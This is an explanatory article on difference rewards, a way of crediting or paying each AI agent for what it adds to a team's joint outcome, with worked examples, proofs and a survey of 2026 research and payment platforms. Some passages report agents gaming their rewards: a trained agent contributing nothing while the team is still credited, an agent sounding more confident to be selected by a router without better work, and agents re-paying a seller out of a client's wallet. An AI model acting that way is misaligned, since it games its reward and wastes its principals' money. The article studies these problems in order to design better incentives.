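# Difference rewards: paying AI agents for what they add to a joint outcome

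## Joint outcomes, individual pay and the AI agents that receive it

A difference reward scores one member of a team by taking the joint outcome, which is the value of what the team produced, and subtracting the value it would have produced if that member's action were replaced by a default, such as doing nothing. Researchers devised it around 2000 to train teams of learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour in response to a numerical score. Developers now use versions of it to train teams of language models, and a few platforms use related rules to pay people who contribute models or updates to a model still in training.

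Difference rewards address the problem of credit assignment. Several agents produce one result with a single value, and someone has to set a separate reward or payment for each agent. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models and traces the difficulty to the final score, which carries little information about which word, step, tool call or agent led to it. Much of that literature is about identifying which of a single agent's many steps mattered. Only four of the 56 core methods in the survey were built to divide credit among several agents.

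The obvious way to avoid the problem is a shared reward, which gives every agent the joint outcome or a fixed share of it. This doesn't require measuring anything about individuals, but it has a flaw that a small example can show.

### Two coders and a tester

A client wants a piece of software and will pay whatever it turns out to be worth. Three agents are available, each with a different owner. A and B write code and are interchangeable. Either can do the whole job, and using both adds nothing. C tests the code. Tests are worthless without code, but tested code is worth much more than untested code. Running A or B costs its owner 20, and running C costs 10.

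| Agents at work | Joint outcome | Total cost | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| A and B | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| A and C | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| B and C | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| A, B and C | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The best team is one coder plus the tester, which leaves 70.

If the client splits the outcome equally among whoever takes part, the owners of A and C receive 50 each when only those two agents work. If B joins, the software is still worth 100, but B's owner collects a third of it, about 33, and clears about 13 after a cost of 20. B's owner therefore joins. Profit falls from 30 to about 13 for A's owner and from 40 to about 23 for C's owner. Together they lose about 33, while B's owner gains about 13. The difference of 20 is the cost of running B, a coder that adds nothing to the software's value.

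With all three in the team, A's owner can do better still by leaving A idle. B's code is enough to keep the outcome at 100, so A's owner still receives a third, at no cost. Economists call this free-riding, which means taking a share of a joint product without bearing the cost of making it. B's owner has the same option, but if both owners leave their agents idle, C has nothing to test and everyone gets zero.

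Under an equal split, an agent that the team needs can also free-ride, because each owner has less reason to do useful work as the team grows. C's testing raises the outcome by 40 and costs C's owner 10. In a team of three, the owner receives about 13 of that 40, just enough to justify the cost. With two more interchangeable coders, that share falls to 8, and the owner would rationally skip the tests.

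### Shared rewards in training

All of this assumes that each agent has an owner who pays the costs and keeps the proceeds. Agents have no such owners while a developer is training them as a team, but shared rewards still cause problems then, mostly because they are noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the developer has the team attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. Suppose C tests carelessly in an attempt where A's code happens to contain no bugs. The attempt scores well, so under a shared reward the update reinforces C's careless testing along with A's good coding. Such accidents average out over enough attempts, but this takes more attempts when there are more agents whose behaviour varies between attempts.

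Kimi K2.5 is an open model that can split a task among many copies of itself. Its developers froze the subagents and trained only the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work, because "a correct final answer does not guarantee flawless subagent execution" (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026), and a failure does not mean that every subagent erred. This avoids the problem of crediting each subagent for a joint outcome, but the subagents learn nothing from the team's results.

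Something that looks like free-riding appears when developers train every agent on one outcome. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a pair of agents solving mathematics problems, one planning and the other carrying out the steps. They estimated each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to what that agent had just written and measuring how much the next output changed. Training greatly reduced the second agent's influence, and it often left its turn blank or merely summarised the plan. The pair's score on 500 problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems that could easily be chance, so the loss of influence is the stronger finding. The shared reward was only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues found that a term in the training formula, meant to stop long conversations from counting too heavily,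 favoured short ones, and a conversation is shorter when one agent contributes nothing. Removing the term reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

There is good evidence, though, that a shared reward can be enough to train a useful team. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a chief executive and up to eight hired specialists, and gave every agent identical credit for the total result. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. They also cite older work in which game-playing agents trained on the team reward alone did as well as agents trained with methods built for credit assignment. Training *Avalon-M1* did require large batches, which grew from 200 to 900 groups of attempts per step, and Zarov and colleagues accept that uniform credit may over- or underestimate what particular agents contribute.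 They doubt that their method alone would scale to hundreds of agents, and offer it as a baseline for other methods to beat.

Other developers try to separate the contributions. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) covers teams that research a question online, and uses a judge to assess what each subagent's report added. This way, a helpful subagent isn't blamed when the team fails, and a harmful one isn't credited when the team succeeds. The review *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes several methods that still give every agent the same team reward, and lists free-riding as a problem that at least one of them leaves unsolved.

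### What it can mean to pay an AI agent

An owner received money in the example, while nobody received anything in Avalon-M1, although the word "reward" is standard in both settings. "Paying an AI agent" covers at least three arrangements, which require different things of the agent.

A training reward is a number that an algorithm uses to change a model. The agents in Avalon-M1 all run on the same weights, the stored numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read so far. Zarov and colleagues compare those weights to a gene pool, in which roles that succeed become more common. The comparison is apt because an agent does not have to want reward, or even have any information that a reward exists, for training to work, just as an organism does not have to want offspring for selection to work. Whether training produces a model with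 aims of its own is a separate and serious question, but the method works in either case.

Money is different, because it goes to the person or firm that owns the agent. Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Decentralized LLM-based MAS*, describe agents from different organisations working together on a platform that can neither inspect nor control them. In one of their cases, separate agents handle scheduling, information lookup and problem resolution for a customer, and the platform allocates credit according to how satisfied the customer was. The platform uses this credit to influence "the entity behind" each agent, which can respond by improving the agent, running it more cheaply or withdrawing it. The position paper *To Achieve Truly Generalist Models, We Need to Incentivize Collaboration* applies the same idea to whoever holds data, model weights or computing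 power, and argues that they will cooperate only if they regard the division of revenue as fair. In all these cases the incentive depends on the owner wanting money, while the agent only has to do what its owner set it up to do.

An operator can also reward agents with computing power, a larger budget or more work. Often this is selection again. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market for AI agents, the market periodically shuts down the poorest agent and copies the richest, so whatever made an agent rich spreads. Reputation can have a similar but milder effect. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that a better record may bring an agent more requests, larger tasks and larger payments. An operator who sends more work to agents with good records will get better work on average, whether or not those agents want anything.

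Promising a running agent a bigger budget for good work can make it try harder only if the agent behaves as though the budget were worth having. Of the arrangements described here, this is the only one that depends on something like a want in the agent itself, and an operator would have to test for that before relying on it. Giving the agent money does not replace the test. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), agents carried wallets filled with a client's money, and when a seller demanded a second payment for data they had already bought, they paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. Because the agents were spending someone else's funds, the result does not measure what they might want for themselves, but it does count against assuming that an agent will guard the money in its wallet.

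### How platforms pay agents in 2026

Platforms that pay for agents' services mostly work with the second of these meanings, money for an owner, and two arrangements recur.

One form of payment is a price per request. Under x402, a protocol for payments over the web, an agent asks a server for data or computation, the server replies with its terms, and the agent signs a transfer of a digital currency pegged to the dollar. An intermediary submits the transfer to a blockchain and covers the fee. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced these payments on Base, the main blockchain they studied, over 280 days ending in June 2026. They counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. About 21% of the payments were fictitious, with the money moving in a closed loop, and another 64% stayed inside one cluster of linked wallets. The 25,163 services on offer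 traced back to 811 recipients, 249 of whom had ever earned at least $10. The market is therefore much smaller than the payment count suggests, and the count is a poor guide to what any agent is worth to a customer.

The other arrangement is escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until the work is done. In *ERC-8183*, a draft standard by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), a client funds a job, a provider submits work, and an evaluator accepts or rejects it. Only the evaluator can mark the job complete, and acceptance releases the money. In *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this escrow with an evaluator free to approve or reject at will. It paid for all 12 defective submissions and only 8 of 16 sound ones. They built those cases to expose failures, so the figures do not estimate how often such failures occur in practice. With an objective check that the provider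 could trigger itself, the escrow paid for every sound submission and no defective one.

Even a perfect evaluator would not solve the credit assignment problem. Escrow ties payment to one deliverable at a price agreed beforehand. A client who hired A, B and C under three such contracts would pay both A and B for working code, because both submissions pass. The client would have bought the same thing twice, even though each contract worked as intended. Whoever assembles the team has to prevent this, and that may itself be an agent. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reported in June that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX was opening a market where agents hire one another and settle the bills autonomously. A few systems, including the hedge fund Numerai and the distributed-training scheme Gauntlet, do pay participants based on a measure of what each one added.

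### What each agent adds

The difference reward is one such measure. It is the joint outcome with every agent at work minus the joint outcome with one agent's action replaced by the default. If the default is that the agent is absent, the difference reward is the agent's marginal contribution to the team. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes difference rewards this way.

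When A, B and C all work, the software is worth 100. Without A it is still worth 100, because B can write the code, so A's difference reward is 0. B's is also 0, because A can write the code. Without C, the two coders produce untested software worth 60, so C's difference reward is 40.

If these amounts are paid as money, they fix the problem with the equal split. B's owner no longer has a reason to join a team that already has A and C, since B would cost 20 to run and earn nothing. But A earns nothing either, even though without both coders C would have no code to test and the outcome would fall from 100 to 0. The client gets software worth 100 and pays 40 for it, all to the tester's owner, while the owners of the two agents that wrote the code each lose 20.

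## How a difference reward is calculated and why it follows the joint outcome

The payments of 0, 0 and 40 in the software example come from one formula, applied to each agent in turn:

D_i = G(a_i, a_-i) − G(c_i, a_-i)

G is the joint outcome, i is the agent whose reward the operator wants to know, a_i is that agent's action, and a_-i is the list of all the other agents' actions. In the second term, the default, c_i, replaces a_i, and a_-i stays the same. For the tester, C, a_i is "test the code", a_-i is "A and B both write it" and c_i is "do nothing", so C's reward is 100 − 60 = 40.

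Each D_i is a separate comparison with the full team, so the rewards need not add up to G. For A, B and C, they totalled 40 when G was 100. In a three-agent example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), they are 6, 6 and 3, a total of 15, which is one more than the agents produced. The formula is meant to give each agent a reason to increase G, not to divide G among them.

The difference reward comes from NASA's Ames Research Center, where David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer were looking for ways to run large systems, such as communication networks and satellite constellations, with many separate learning programs and little central control. They called such a system a "collective intelligence". In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they asked which reward each program should pursue for the whole system to do well. One of their answers was the "wonderful life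 utility", another name for the difference reward. It is named after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees what his town would have been like without him.

Unlike a platform, Wolpert and Tumer could choose their agents' goals, so they didn't need auctions or other ways to get honest behaviour from participants with goals of their own.

### Why the reward moves with the outcome

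A reward is factored if, when an agent changes its own action, the reward rises exactly when the joint outcome rises. The proof that D_i is factored takes one line. Suppose agent i switches from a_i to some other action b_i while everyone else carries on as before. Its reward changes by

[G(b_i, a_-i) − G(c_i, a_-i)] − [G(a_i, a_-i) − G(c_i, a_-i)] = G(b_i, a_-i) − G(a_i, a_-i)

The counterfactual outcome appears in both brackets and cancels, which leaves the change in G. If an agent's action raises the joint outcome by 40, its reward also rises by 40, and if the action lowers the outcome by 10, the reward falls by 10. This holds for any default c_i, although the choice of default matters for other reasons.

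When an agent changes its behaviour, its difference reward changes by the same amount as the joint outcome, G. A factored reward only has to change in the same direction. Wolpert and Tumer proved that a reward is factored if and only if, for any given behaviour by the other agents, it is an increasing function of G. A shared reward is therefore factored, and so is a third of one. The size of the change matters when acting has a cost. An equal split among three owners pays an agent's owner only a third of what the agent adds, while a difference payment pays the full amount.

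A factored reward also doesn't prevent one agent's action from lowering another agent's reward. If A and C are working and B joins, G stays at 100 and B's reward is 0, but A's reward falls from 100 to 0.

The proof depends on the second term being the same before and after the switch, so agent i's action must not change the default, how the operator computes the counterfactual outcome, or the other agents' actions used in that computation. The last condition often fails in practice. For example, if C reads A's code before deciding how thoroughly to test it, A's action changes C's action, which appears in both terms. An agent can also exploit this influence deliberately.

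Wolpert and Tumer solved this by replacing more than the agent's own action. They defined an agent's "effect set" as everything, at any later time, that a change in its action would alter, and they fixed the whole set at preset values in the second term. The agent can't affect what remains, so the cancellation holds. The resulting history may be impossible, which they considered a strength because the calculation needs only a record of what happened and a formula for G, not a model of what would have happened otherwise.

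The operator does have to know what belongs in the effect set. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, thought it could often be approximated with little knowledge of the system's dynamics. That seems plausible for routers in a network, but less so for language models working on a shared document, where an early message can influence everything written later. If the effect set includes the whole project, the second term becomes a constant, and D_i is the shared reward minus a fixed number. D_i is still factored, but it has no advantage over the shared reward.

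### How the subtraction removes noise

A shared reward is also factored, so the case for difference rewards in training rests on a second property, learnability, which is how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own action compared with the actions of others. Wolpert and Tumer defined learnability as the average change in the reward when the agent's action varies and the others' actions stay fixed, divided by the average change when the others' actions vary and the agent's stays fixed.

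Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare the two properties to features of a pay package. Stock options are factored, because whatever raises the company's value also raises the value of the options. They work better in small companies than in large ones, where an employee can hardly see the effect of a day's work on the share price.

Suppose 100 agents make independent contributions with equal variance, and G is the sum of those contributions. Under a shared reward, agent i accounts for 1% of the variance in its own reward, and the other 99 agents account for the rest. Under a difference reward, the other agents' contributions appear in both terms and cancel. This leaves agent i's contribution minus what it would have contributed under the default, so all of the variance comes from agent i.

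Difference rewards greatly shorten training. Suppose each of 100 agents picks at random between a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth 0. For any one agent, the combined contribution of the other 99 has a standard deviation of about 5, much larger than the difference of 1 between its own two actions. If agents are rewarded with the team's total, the team needs about 400 attempts before that difference is two standard errors from zero. With difference rewards, each agent needs to try each action only once.

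The number of attempts in this example is four times the number of other agents, so it grows linearly with team size. Bagnell and Ng proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns from a global reward alone needs a number of examples that grows roughly linearly with the number of agents. Avalon-M1's large batches are consistent with this.

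The cancellation is complete only because G is a sum. When agents' contributions interact, the subtraction removes only the part of the others' influence that would be the same without agent i. For example, if C is testing, A's reward for writing the code is 100 when B is idle and 0 when B is also writing it, so A's reward still depends heavily on B even though it is factored.

No reward formula can always remove the noise from other agents' actions and still follow the joint outcome. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of two agents that each choose a positive or negative number, where the joint outcome G is the product of the two. Whether the first agent should raise its number depends on the sign of the second agent's. A reward based only on the first number would contain no noise, but for one of the two signs it would push the first agent in the wrong direction.

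### Comparing an agent with its own average

The proof that D_i is factored uses only the fact that the subtracted term doesn't depend on a_i. Any quantity calculated from the other agents' actions would do as well. The least noisy choice is the one that tracks G most closely, because it removes the most of what the others contributed. Using only the other agents' actions, the best prediction of G is its average over the actions that agent i might have taken. Wolpert and Tumer reached this answer under some simplifying approximations, and called the result the aristocrat utility:

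AU_i = G(a_i, a_-i) − Σ p_i(b) G(b, a_-i)

The sum runs over every action b open to the agent, and p_i(b) is the probability that the agent takes it.

Suppose A and B are writing code and C tests it in three attempts out of four. The outcome is worth 100 when C tests and 60 when it doesn't, so the average is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90. The aristocrat utility subtracts this average from the actual outcome, so C's reward is 100 − 90 = 10 when it tests and 60 − 90 = −30 when it doesn't. With "do nothing" as the default, the two rewards would be 40 and 0. The gap is 40 either way, so both versions favour testing equally. However, the aristocrat utility always averages zero over the agent's own behaviour. This is convenient in training, but as a payment it would leave C's owner with nothing, on average, to cover the cost of running C.

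The calculation is also circular, because the average depends on how often C tests, which the reward is meant to change. If C learns to test every time, the average rises to 100 and the reward for testing falls to 0. For this reason, Wolpert and Tumer often preferred a fixed default close to the agent's average action.

COMA, short for "counterfactual multi-agent", avoids the circularity. To build it, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, trained a neural network called a critic to predict the total reward the team would go on to collect, given the situation s and everyone's actions. If Q is the critic's prediction and π_i(b) is the probability that agent i chooses b, the agent's score is

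A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_-i) − Σ π_i(b) Q(s, b, a_-i)

This score is called a counterfactual advantage. It has the same form as the aristocrat utility but replaces G with a learned critic's prediction, so it needs neither a hand-picked default nor a new simulation for each agent. Its accuracy depends on the critic's accuracy.

The circularity does no harm here because of how COMA uses the score. In policy-gradient training, each update shifts probability towards actions in proportion to their scores. Adding the same number k to every action's score changes the average update by k times the total change in the probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The subtracted average is the same for every action, so it can change as the agent learns without biasing the update. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) gives the general rule that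 a baseline can be anything that does not depend on the agent's own action.

It follows that, on average, difference rewards and shared rewards push this kind of training in the same direction. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* for a version that takes differences of the reward itself instead of a critic's predictions. The subtraction makes the updates vary less without changing their average. A developer who can run enough attempts should therefore be able to train without it, which fits with Avalon-M1's success. The equivalence doesn't hold when the reward is money, because an owner compares the payment with the cost of taking part, and the amount subtracted can determine whether taking part is worthwhile.

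COMA treats the agents as acting simultaneously, but language-model agents often take turns. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adapts the aristocrat utility to this case. It holds fixed only what the agent had seen when it acted, and lets the later agents respond afresh to each alternative action. An agent's credit is the expected joint outcome given its action, minus the expected joint outcome before it chose.

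Suppose A works first and writes either clear or tangled code, with equal probability, and that both are worth the same once tested. C always tests clear code but tests tangled code only half the time. If C tested the code, a calculation that holds C's action fixed gives A zero credit in both cases. If the calculation instead lets C respond to A's choice, clear code leads to 100 and tangled code to an average of 80. The average across A's two options is 90, so A earns +10 for clear code and −10 for tangled. Unlike the simultaneous version, this version credits A for making C's job easier.

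### The best outcome and the traps below it

Everything proved so far concerns one agent changing its action while the others keep theirs. The results are therefore about Nash equilibria, where no agent can do better by changing its own action alone.

A game is an exact potential game if a single function changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. When every agent receives a difference reward, G is such a function, because the term subtracted from G cancels when we compare the agent's rewards before and after the change. The best joint action is therefore an equilibrium, since if any agent could gain by changing its action alone, G would rise above its maximum.

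But there may be other, worse equilibria. Suppose two agents are writing two halves of a program, and each can use an old file format (0) or a new one (1). If the formats differ, the program doesn't run.

| Joint outcome | Agent 2 uses old format (0) | Agent 2 uses new format (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses old format (0) | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 1 uses new format (1) | 0 | 100 |

If both agents use the old format, which is also the default, each agent's difference reward is 0. If one agent switches alone, the program breaks, G falls from 10 to 0, and that agent's reward falls from 0 to −10. Neither agent therefore has a reason to switch alone, even though G would be ten times as high if both used the new format.

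Neither a different default nor a shared reward would help. A different default would shift the rewards for staying and for switching by the same amount. As for a shared reward, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, call two games "strategically equivalent" when each agent's payoffs differ only by a term that depends on the other agents' actions. Games with difference rewards and shared rewards are equivalent in this sense, so they have the same equilibria, good and bad.

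Wolpert and Tumer's 1999 paper described the equilibria of a factored system as local maxima of G. Tumer and Wolpert gave a more careful description in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. At an equilibrium, no agent can raise G by changing its own action alone, but several agents might raise it by changing their actions together. In the table, reaching the better outcome takes a diagonal move, which requires such a joint change.

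Whether a team falls into this trap depends on how often its agents use each format at the start. If agent 2 uses the new format with probability q, agent 1 can expect an outcome of 100q from the new format and 10(1 − q) from the old one. The new format is better whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9%. Two agents that begin by choosing at random will probably find the good equilibrium. If both have settled on the old format and try the new one only 5% of the time, they will learn to stop trying it.

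In general, a surviving equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. The 10 in the table could be 1, or 0.01, and neither agent would gain by switching alone. But if extra work never lowers G, and G is submodular, meaning that an agent adds less the more agents are already present, then every equilibrium reaches at least half of the best possible outcome. Vetta proved this in 2002, and *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (2016) restates the theorem. For difference rewards with absence as the default, the bound holds because no agent at an equilibrium could earn more by switching to its part in the best plan. Under submodularity, the best plan therefore beats the current outcome by at most the sum of the agents' current rewards, and that sum is at most the current value of G.

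Suppose one archive holds findings worth 10 and another holds findings worth 9. Agent 1 can search either, but agent 2 can search only the first. If agent 1 searches the first archive and agent 2 does nothing, the outcome is 10, and neither agent can increase its reward by changing its choice alone. If agent 1 searched the second archive and agent 2 searched the first, the outcome would be 19. How far the outcome can fall below the best possible one also depends on the reward rule. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) derives exact worst-case ratios for submodular problems under two rules. One rewards each agent with its marginal contribution, and the other uses the Shapley value, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team.

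Learning agents may also rarely settle into a worst case. In the archive example, agent 2 loses nothing by searching the first archive, and once it does, agent 1 does better by searching the second. Piliouras and colleagues proved something similar for congestion games, in which agents choose among shared resources that work less well as more agents use them. The equilibria that set the theoretical worst case in these games are unstable, and typical learning processes move away from them from almost any starting point. In the file-format trap, by contrast, each agent strictly loses by switching alone, so small experiments lead back to the old format, and both agents must change at once to get out.

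## Choosing the default that an agent is compared with

When an agent changes its action, its difference reward changes by the same amount as the joint outcome, whichever default the operator picks. But the default determines how much the operator subtracts, and so whether the agent's owner ends up with a large payment, a small one or a loss.

Take the best team from the software example, one coder (A) and the tester (C). Suppose A writes good code three times in four, worth 100 once C has tested it, and sloppy code otherwise, worth 80. Running A still costs 20. The operator could compare A with:

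- no coder at all, which leaves an outcome of 0;
- a fixed action, such as handing C a template the client already owns, worth 50 once tested;
- a cheaper model in A's place, with which the team would reach 70;
- A's own average, which is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 80 = 95.

| Default for A | Outcome subtracted | Pay for good code | Pay for sloppy code | Average pay after A's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
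| No coder | 0 | 100 | 80 | 75 |
| The client's template | 50 | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| A cheaper model | 70 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| A's own average | 95 | 5 | −15 | −20 |

Good code earns 20 more than sloppy code in every row, so the incentive to write good code is the same under all four defaults. A developer who is only training A needs only that difference. An owner also looks at the last column, and would withdraw A from the team under the last default.

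### No agent, or a neutral action

Comparing an agent with its absence measures what the team would lose if the agent dropped out and nobody replaced it. This comparison works whenever the rest of the team can still run, and it pays the agent its full marginal contribution. But if the client could easily have found another coder, 100 overstates what the client gained by hiring A.

If the default is a fixed neutral action, the reward measures how much better the agent did than it would have done by taking that action. When actions are numbers, such as the amount of traffic to send down a line, zero is a natural choice and often has the same effect as removing the agent. Wolpert and Tumer used zero in their 1999 paper. Tumer and Wolpert later let the designer fix the default at any of the agent's possible moves.

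A language model's actions are messages, and none is an obvious default. The default for a planner could be an empty message, a restatement of the task or a stock instruction to work step by step. Each would probably lead to a different outcome, and so to a different reward. Foerster and colleagues gave the difficulty of choosing a default action as one reason for building COMA without one.

A fixed action can also be far from neutral. In the file-format example, two agents that both use the new format produce an outcome of 100, and the program breaks if either one switches to the old format. Each agent earns 100 for matching its partner's format if the default is the old format, but 0 for the same work if the default is the new one.

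### An agent's own average

Comparing an agent with its own average, as the aristocrat utility does, measures whether it did better than usual. This works for any agent whose behaviour the operator can sample or predict, but it fails as a wage because the payments average zero.

An excellent agent therefore earns no more on average than an incompetent one, so owners have little reason to improve their agents. If the operator updated the average once a month, an owner who improved A until it always wrote good code would gain 5 per job until the next update and nothing after that.

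An operator could add a flat fee of 20 to cover the cost of running A. Whether A's owner takes part would then depend on the fee, and the operator could not use the difference reward to set it.

### Retention and removal

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) name two of these comparisons, retention and removal, in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. Under retention, the operator keeps the agent and averages over its usual outputs. Under removal, the operator deletes the agent and runs the rest of the system with the other agents' outputs held fixed.

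Their main example is a router, a program that receives answers from several agents and deploys one. Only the deployed answer earns a reward. Suppose two agents answer the same prompt, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the router deploys agent 1's answer with probability 0.8. Without agent 1, the router would always deploy agent 2's answer.

A simple way to pay these agents is winner-take-all, which gives the whole reward to the agent whose answer the router deployed. Ben-Gal and Tong compare it with removal:

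| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Expected joint outcome | Agent 1's pay, winner-take-all | Agent 1's pay, removal | Reward agent 1 takes from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Agent 1's winner-take-all pay always equals its removal pay plus the reward it takes from agent 2. When both answers are right, agent 1 adds nothing, because agent 2's answer would have done just as well, but winner-take-all still pays agent 1 an average of 0.8 for displacing agent 2. When agent 1 is wrong and agent 2 is right, agent 1 lowers the team's reward by 0.8, but winner-take-all does not penalize it.

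The same flaw affects training. Ben-Gal and Tong proved that winner-take-all trains an agent to maximise its own expected reward from being selected, and that the bias comes entirely from the reward the agent displaces. Suppose agent 1 learns to sound more confident, and the router starts choosing it nine times in ten. If both answers are right, the joint outcome is still 1 and agent 1's removal pay is still 0, but its winner-take-all pay rises to 0.9. The bias disappears if the router's choice doesn't depend on the content of the answers, as when it chooses at random. A marketplace that pays only the agent it selects has the same problem whenever sellers can influence the selection without doing better work.

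Retention and removal give agent 1 different average rewards. Suppose agent 2 is right on this prompt and agent 1 is right 60% of the time. The expected outcome is 1 when agent 1 is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, an average of 0.68. Retention subtracts this average, so agent 1 gets 0.32 for a right answer and −0.48 for a wrong one, which averages zero. Removal gives it 0 and −0.8, which averages −0.32. Both are sound for training because the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers is 0.8 either way. But only the negative average under removal shows that the team would do better on this prompt without agent 1.

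Retention is defined for every system because no agent leaves, whereas removal requires a system that still runs with an agent missing. Removal is also guaranteed to train agents in the right direction only when the operator compares the full team with the team minus one agent. If the operator compares two smaller teams, neither is the team in training.

### When the team cannot run without the agent

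If a planner passes work to a coder and the coder passes it to a tester, removing the coder stops the pipeline, and many methods then score the team as zero. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, object that this confuses an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. A's pay of 100, which comes from comparing A with having no coder, has this defect because C needs code from somewhere, and even the client's template would have been worth 50.

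Lu and colleagues measured the effect in teams of GPT-5.4 agents on four benchmarks, covering Minecraft crafting, office work, online-style research and competitive programming. They ran every possible combination of agents and averaged the effect of removing each one, which gives its Shapley value. In the programming teams, only the Coder agent had a tool for editing the solution, so any model in that role would look indispensable. Removing the Coder lowered the success rate by 0.62 or 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the two arrangements without an orchestrator.

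*Agent That Matters* reports a similar pattern in MetaGPT, a system whose agents have job titles from a software company. On two coding benchmarks, the Product Manager was a dominant "veto player", meaning an agent whose absence can make the whole team fail. The QA Engineer added almost nothing or made the results worse.

When an operator pays agents in such a team by comparing the outcome with what would happen in each agent's absence, part of the payment reflects a design decision. The Coder is essential because someone gave it a tool that no other agent has. If that was the operator, there is little reason for the Coder's owner to collect the whole 0.62.

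### When an empty message is not an absence

A pipeline of language models often keeps running if the operator deletes one agent's message, because the next agent still receives a prompt. But that prompt has a gap in it, which never happens in normal operation.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, make this precise. Let P be the distribution of what a downstream agent reads when the upstream agent writes normally, and let Q be the distribution when the operator substitutes an empty message. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the workflow copies messages word for word into the next prompt, then

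TV(P, Q) ≥ 1 − (the probability that the upstream agent writes an empty message)

A model told to write a plan practically never writes nothing, so the distance is close to 1. The outcome may still change little, because the downstream agent may do equally well with either kind of prompt. Chen and colleagues prove that the average change in the outcome is at most TV(P, Q) times the gap between the best and worst expected outcomes across downstream prompts. Running the team more times doesn't shrink the change, because it is a real difference between two situations and not a sampling error.

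They call this change a bias because they want to know how one message compares with others the same agent might have written. The change is the same for every message the agent could have sent at that point, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it differs from agent to agent, so it distorts comparisons between agents. Their own method replaces the message with another plausible one and reruns the team from there.

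If an operator pays an agent by comparison with its absence, the "bias" is the agent's average wage, which is the outcome with the agent minus the outcome without it. The run with the empty message should therefore resemble the team that the operator would have had without the agent. In one of the workflows that Chen and colleagues tested, a Reasoner advises an Actor, and a Verifier checks the result. The Actor's instructions refer to "the Reasoner's guidance" even when the guidance is blank. An operator who permanently removed the Reasoner would rewrite those instructions. If the missing guidance leads the Actor to make mistakes, the Reasoner is paid for preventing a problem that exists only because the team was built around a Reasoner.

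Chen and colleagues blanked the Reasoner's message on 150 mathematics problems. They looked closely at 52 where the message had an above-median influence on the final answer and where different messages led to different success rates. On those 52, the Reasoner's presence raised the success rate by only 0.02 on average, but the average absolute effect was 0.20. Some of that variation is chance, because the estimate for each problem with the Reasoner present came from 16 runs. A placeholder message that kept the Reasoner in the conversation but contributed nothing gave results indistinguishable from the empty message. The choice between these two defaults therefore hardly mattered in this workflow, though payments would have varied widely from problem to problem.

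### A substitute model

A substitute avoids both difficulties because the pipeline still runs and the downstream agents receive an ordinary message. The comparison measures how much better the agent is than an alternative the operator could have used. It works whenever another model can take over the agent's instructions and tools.

With the cheaper model as the default, A earns 100 − 70 = 30 for good code, instead of the 100 it would have earned with no coder as the default. If the client could have used the cheaper model, 30 is much closer to what A added, because the client could have had the other 70 without A.

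The operator should also count the cost of running the substitute. If that cost is 5, A should earn 35, which is the 30 it adds to the outcome plus the 5 saved by not running the substitute. After A's cost of 20, its owner keeps 15. This equals what A adds once all costs are included, since the team nets 100 − 20 − 10 = 70 with A and 70 − 5 − 10 = 55 with the substitute. On an open platform, the substitute may be a rival agent with its own owner and costs.

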